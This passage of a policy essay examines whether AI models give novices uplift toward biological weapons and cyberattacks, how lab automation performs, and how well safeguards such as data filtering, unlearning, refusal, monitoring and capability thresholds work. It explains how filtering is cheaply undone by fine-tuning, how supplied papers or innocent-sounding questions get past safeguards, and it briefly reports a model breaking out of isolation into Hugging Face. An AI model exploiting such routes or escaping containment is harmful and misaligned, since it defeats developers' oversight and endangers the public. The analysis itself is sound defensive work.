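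Having a person involved did seem to help on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, where novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants found some of the questions posted online, so the novices' score may be too high.

For tasks that a model can do by itself, a trial of novices may therefore underestimate what a novice could achieve by handing over the work. The usual worry is the opposite, that tests of a model alone exaggerate its value to a beginner. In the Active Site trial, which used models of about the same age, most of the novices still failed at the laboratory work. A model can't take over that work unless something else carries out the physical steps.

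### Can bench work become software work?

A customer who lacks manual skill can hire a remotely operated laboratory, whose machines and staff carry out instructions sent over the internet. The staff still need manual skill, and they can ask what an order is for or refuse it. The customer also can't see or touch the samples, so he depends on the laboratory to notice problems that its instruments don't record.

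Somebody has to turn a written procedure into exact commands before a machine can carry it out. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that repairs mistakes in a procedure, breaks the work into units, and assigns each unit to one of 45 kinds of device or to a person. The software made the right assignment 74.7% of the time, and it wrote valid code for 63.3% of the units that a machine could do. If a project had five such units and the errors were independent, the chance of valid code for all five would be 0.633⁵, or about 10%.

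Even valid code may describe the wrong experiment. The code scored 53.8 out of 100 when two language models graded how faithfully it followed the intended work. Li and colleagues say their measures don't show how an experiment would turn out, since they ran none of the procedures in a laboratory.

Much of the difficulty comes from what written procedures leave out. Li and colleagues took correct procedures and replaced exact instructions with vague ones, such as "an appropriate amount". Their best version scored only 35 out of 100 at restoring the missing information. A trained technician often knows what amount is appropriate, but a machine needs a number. The technician's knowledge is weak tacit knowledge, which a laboratory has to find and write down if it wants to automate its work.

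Software does much better when people have already described what the equipment can do. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) gave an AI agent a full description of the devices in a laboratory and the tasks each could perform. A program checked each procedure before it was run and returned any errors to the agent, which corrected them. In 65 trials, the agent's first finished procedure was correct 97% of the time. In one of the two failures, the agent tried to mix colours without first fetching a beaker.

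However, these laboratories existed only in simulation, and the agent combined tasks that programmers had already defined. Much of the skill came from those programmers. A scientist could use their work without having their skill, but she would need somebody to extend the system for any task they had not included.

Robots that respond to what they see might be more flexible. In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. On a simulated laboratory test, it had the highest average success rate of the models they compared. They relied heavily on simulated demonstrations because collecting real ones requires expensive instruments and expert supervision. But in their simulator, the liquid in a beaker is a coloured shape that moves to the next container when the robot pours successfully, so a robot is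 unlikely to learn from it how to avoid splashes or bubbles. They write that carrying out a procedure at the bench still requires a human operator.

In *Pipette*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used another simulator to train three robot models on 12 laboratory tasks, with 30 human demonstrations each. They then replayed the demonstrations with small changes in lighting, speed and movement, and kept only the replays that succeeded. Training on these extra examples raised one model's average success rate from 40.4% to 71.8%, but another's only from 37.3% to 44.1%. The gains were less reliable for tasks that required precise placement and steady contact, which people also need practice to do well.

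Less evidence comes from real laboratories. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 suggested improvements to a routine technique for copying DNA. Scientists carried out the suggestions and gave GPT-5 the results, and over several rounds the technique became 79 times as efficient. This resembles the museum volunteer's agent more closely than the novices' conversations did, because the model received real results and used them to choose the next experiment. But each round took a day or two instead of seconds, and trained people did the lab work.

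The project also tested a robot that followed instructions in ordinary English. When it ran the standard procedure and one of GPT-5's improved versions, it found a relative gain of 2.13 times, close to the scientists' 2.39. But with either procedure it produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the scientists did. OpenAI suggests that the robot needs more precise liquid handling and temperature control, and that it has yet to reproduce "the nuances of manual cell handling techniques". The robot was therefore already useful for choosing between two procedures, but a person would have been much better at making the product.

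New technology has removed some of the need for skill in biology, but less than people have long predicted. When a standard part or a machine fails, as some of the iGEM teams' parts did, its users need the kind of understanding it was supposed to replace.

AI could change this by also helping to diagnose the failure. If the fault is in the instructions, an agent can correct them, as it did with the photographs. But if a tube is loose or a sensor is dirty, somebody has to find the fault and fix it by hand. Physical automation will also spread more slowly than software, because each laboratory has to buy, install and maintain its own machines. For now, organisations that already have equipment and technicians are likely to benefit more than a beginner working alone.

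## What follows for withholding hazardous knowledge from models?

A developer who doesn't want a model to help with weapons or cyberattacks can withhold facts, advice during the work, or action. In the soldering example, the temperature at which solder melts is a fact, and the suggestion that the pad was too cold is advice. Action would be a machine soldering the joint on the model's instructions. Developers use four main safeguards:

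- Filtering leaves texts about a dangerous subject out of the data from which a model learns.
- Removal after training, or "unlearning", tries to erase such knowledge from a finished model.
- Refusal means that the model declines a request, often with the help of safety classifiers.
- Limits on tools restrict what a model can run, look up or order.

| Safeguard | Facts | Advice during the work | Action |
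|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Yes, unless somebody supplies them | Only if it depends on the missing facts | Only if it depends on the missing facts |
| Removal after training | Yes, but usually easy to undo | As for filtering, though some methods go further | As for filtering, though some methods go further |
| Refusal | If the danger is recognisable | If the danger is recognisable | If the danger is recognisable |
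| Limits on tools | Only facts the model would look up | No | Yes |

A request for a weapon design is easy to recognise, but a question about why cells are dying could come from any biology student. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point out in their review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that weapons work and ordinary research often use the same materials and technology. Refusal is therefore better at withholding dangerous facts than ordinary advice that someone will misuse.

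### Leaving facts out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training language models from scratch. Each model was small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the training documents by dropping any that contained at least two terms from a list about hazardous biology.

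The researchers then tested the models on the biology questions in the WMDP benchmark. Each question has four possible answers, but always picking the longest gets 46% right, so the researchers left out questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also ran a version in which the models couldn't compare the answers, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' scores on other subjects didn't noticeably fall.

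These questions test knowledge of facts, so the result doesn't show how well a filtered model could advise someone doing lab work. Its advice would probably be worse when the answer depended on a missing fact, but it might still explain a common problem that ordinary biology texts cover.

Filtering's main advantage is that it is harder to undo than removing knowledge after training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on texts of their choice. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning usually reverse removal after training, probably because the removal only hides the knowledge. A filtered model has to learn the subject. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

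Filtering also seems to work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. An unfiltered model could match their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text with about one 7,000th of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the unfiltered model needed about one 30th. They could still train the filtered models to refuse medical questions, even though refusing might seem to require understanding the subject.

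In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences rather than text. Larger models are generally better at predicting the effects of mutations. When the researchers left viral proteins out of the training data, the models kept 99% of this improvement for other proteins but only 36% for viral ones. However, fine-tuning the largest model on viral proteins restored its lost abilities for about $80 of computing.

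Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. This may be too low, because they based it on a fine-tuning run that didn't fully restore the models' scores, but full recovery could cost several times as much and still be cheap. Suppressing the subject during training might raise the cost further. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this with medical knowledge in a model with 1 billion parameters, which then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied, a $50 run would cost $1,000, which is still little for a determined group.

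Suitable texts may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous material to be harder to compile. Some attackers don't know how to fine-tune a model, but an AI agent may be able to do it for them because fine-tuning happens entirely in software.

### When somebody supplies the facts

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using a fact it receives while answering. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions designed to be hard for non-experts unless they had the summary of a particular paper. When given the summary, the filtered models answered well. "Circuit breaking", a method that disrupts a trained model's processing of a dangerous subject, made models do badly even with the summary. But no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied summary together.

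In that test, the researchers had already found the right paper. A trained biologist might know which paper to supply, but a novice might not know that he needs one. A model that can search the web could find it for him.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a filtered model with a search tool would add little, because a person could use the tool directly. O'Brien (2026) now thinks this relied too much on what chatbots could do at the time. He knows how to program, yet he gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that automate his experiments. His example comes from software, where the agent can do the work itself. In laboratory work the gain would be smaller, but a model that has read a paper can still offer more than the paper does, by answering questions about a failed attempt. He concludes that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, and that nobody yet has a robust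 way to stop a model from reasoning about a dangerous subject.

When a model stays on its developer's computers, its ability to use supplied facts can be an advantage, because the developer could give trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive facts and withhold it from everyone else. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine dangerous knowledge during training to certain parameters, which the developer can then delete. The developer could offer the complete model only to people it trusts and give everyone else the version without those parameters.

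### Does withholding facts help if people lack skill?

In the two-factor model, withholding facts reduces the number of successes even if novices fail mainly at the practical work. Suppose filtering lowers the chance of a sound plan from 0.5 to 0.25. If novices have a 0.04 chance of carrying out a sound plan, their successes in a thousand attempts fall from 20 to 10. If trained people have a 0.4 chance, theirs fall from 200 to 100. Filtering prevents fewer successes among less skilled people, but the same share.

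A better objection is that people can get the facts elsewhere. If using the internet brings their chance of a sound plan back to 0.5, filtering achieves nothing. Filtering could prevent the most successes among trained people, but they may also be the hardest to keep the facts from, because they are more likely to find them elsewhere.

Some people reply to the argument about skill that novices also fail because they get facts wrong. The November 2026 reanalysis of the Active Site trial supports this. About half the novices who requested materials for joining DNA chose a wrong combination or method. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also objects that non-experts can't spot errors in a model's guidance. If she is right, novices depend heavily on the model's accuracy, and a model that lacks the facts should be much less useful to them.

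Withholding facts from a model removes, at most, the help the model would have given. In the Active Site trial, people without models joined the DNA at least as often as people with them, so withholding facts from those models would probably have prevented few successes. It would prevent more now if models from 2026 give better advice.

A developer also cannot count on a filtered model to mislead people. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models about health, the answers were less correct and much less coherent. Many users would notice this and look elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching models deliberately false biology but found no convincing benefit beyond filtering. Further training on the false texts often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions.

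### Different users and tasks

A novice may need advice every time something goes wrong, which gives the developer many chances to notice him. If he sent 23 prompts a day, the average in the Active Site trial, and monitoring had an independent 1% chance of flagging each one, the chance of at least one flag within ten days would be about 90% (1 − 0.99²³⁰). The chance would be lower for someone who consistently made his questions sound innocent. Anthropic planned in 2024 to combine immediate blocking with later reviews of conversations, which could catch a pattern that isn't visible in any single question. The developer can do none of this if the novice runs an open-weight model on his own computer.

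A trained person needs fewer answers from a model, and her questions sound more like ordinary research. She can also supply papers and recognise some of the model's mistakes. Refusing her would often mean refusing legitimate scientists too, so developers may prefer to check who she is. But Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can get around such checks. They also expect organised groups to turn information into practical results more easily than a person working alone.

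In software, the skills that make a model dangerous are often skills its users want. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed data about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting weaknesses, the model scored 81.0%, which was higher than its predecessor but lower than the 90.5% scored by a similar version without the restrictions. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores.

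On these figures, filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. If the scores are success rates and each attempt is independent, two attempts at each task would raise the filtered model's success rate to about 96% (1 − 0.19²). The real gain would be smaller because missing knowledge would make some failures repeat, but retries can still make up for some of the performance lost to filtering.

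Limits on what a model can do therefore matter more in software than in laboratory work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes keeping models in isolated test environments during research, monitoring their use by staff, and blocking misuse after release. Isolation can fail, as it did when a model broke into Hugging Face in July. And with an open-weight model, the user decides which tools to connect.

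### What counts as dangerous competence

Developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. OpenAI has a "High" level for biology and chemistry and another for cybersecurity. The table paraphrases Anthropic's 2026 thresholds and OpenAI's from April 2025.

| Threshold | Whom the model helps or replaces | What becomes possible |
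|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds | Making or obtaining, and using, weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| CB-2 | Replaces world-leading specialists | Developing a novel weapon from start to finish |
| High, biology and chemistry | Gives meaningful help to people with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known threats |
| High, cybersecurity | No particular user | Automated attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automated discovery and use of important weaknesses |

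CB-1 and OpenAI's biological threshold concern what people could do with a model's help, so a model doesn't cross either just by knowing dangerous facts. A company has to judge whether the help would lead to practical results. *CB Threat Models*, which summarises Anthropic's definitions, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 and that it gives specific information that saves even experts a lot of time. Saving experts time doesn't show that beginners could make a weapon, but it may be enough reason for precautions when nobody can test the outcome directly.

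The wording also doesn't specify how many people a model must help. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's biological threshold because it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The definition doesn't make clear whether 20 more successes in a thousand, as in the two-factor example, would meet the threshold.

Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a site that tracks companies' terms, the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. A model that saved such a team months of work without replacing its specialists might have met the old definition but not the new one. Anthropic reportedly called the change a clarification. The new wording covers all of a weapon's development, which partly answers Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's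 complaint that analysts focus on the design stage.

OpenAI defines its cyber threshold without reference to a user because the system can do the work itself. In August, OpenAI treated new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High both in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, and that models are now approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds.

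### Policies beyond the model

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that governments should focus on making it harder for weapons programmes to acquire expertise and combine the stages of their work. Export controls can do both. A covert programme that can't buy freely has to collect equipment from several sources, and the pieces may not work well together. Its staff then have to run more experiments to adapt them, which exposes gaps in their knowledge. She wants more help for countries with weak or no export controls.

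She also wants on-site inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Inspections could be useful even if they never caught anybody, because the threat of one has disrupted past programmes. Disruption does particular damage in biology, since living material is sensitive to changes in its surroundings.

These are good proposals for slowing a state or a large organisation. They would do less to slow one person with ordinary equipment, who may not need controlled imports and whose home treaty inspectors would not visit. They also work poorly for software, which is easy to copy. The Indian Express reports that China has nevertheless proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware.

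Ben Ouagrham-Gormley opposes regulation as the first response to a new technology. She would rather have bodies such as the US National Academies study how scientists use AI, what goes wrong and how they fix it, so that any rules rest on that evidence. Such studies would help show which kinds of advice matter most. But waiting for evidence is riskier with an open-weight model, which the developer can't recall once people have copied it, than with a model whose safeguards the developer can still update. Her own aim of disrupting how people acquire expertise could also justify withholding advice, if models turn out to teach more skill than she expects.

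Jia and colleagues warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience as a safeguard. If they are right, governments need controls that work even against skilled people. One option is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Chan and colleagues describe as a natural checkpoint between a design on a computer and a physical organism. Their review also shows why safeguards in the leading chatbots aren't enough. In one survey of specialised AI tools for biology, 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.
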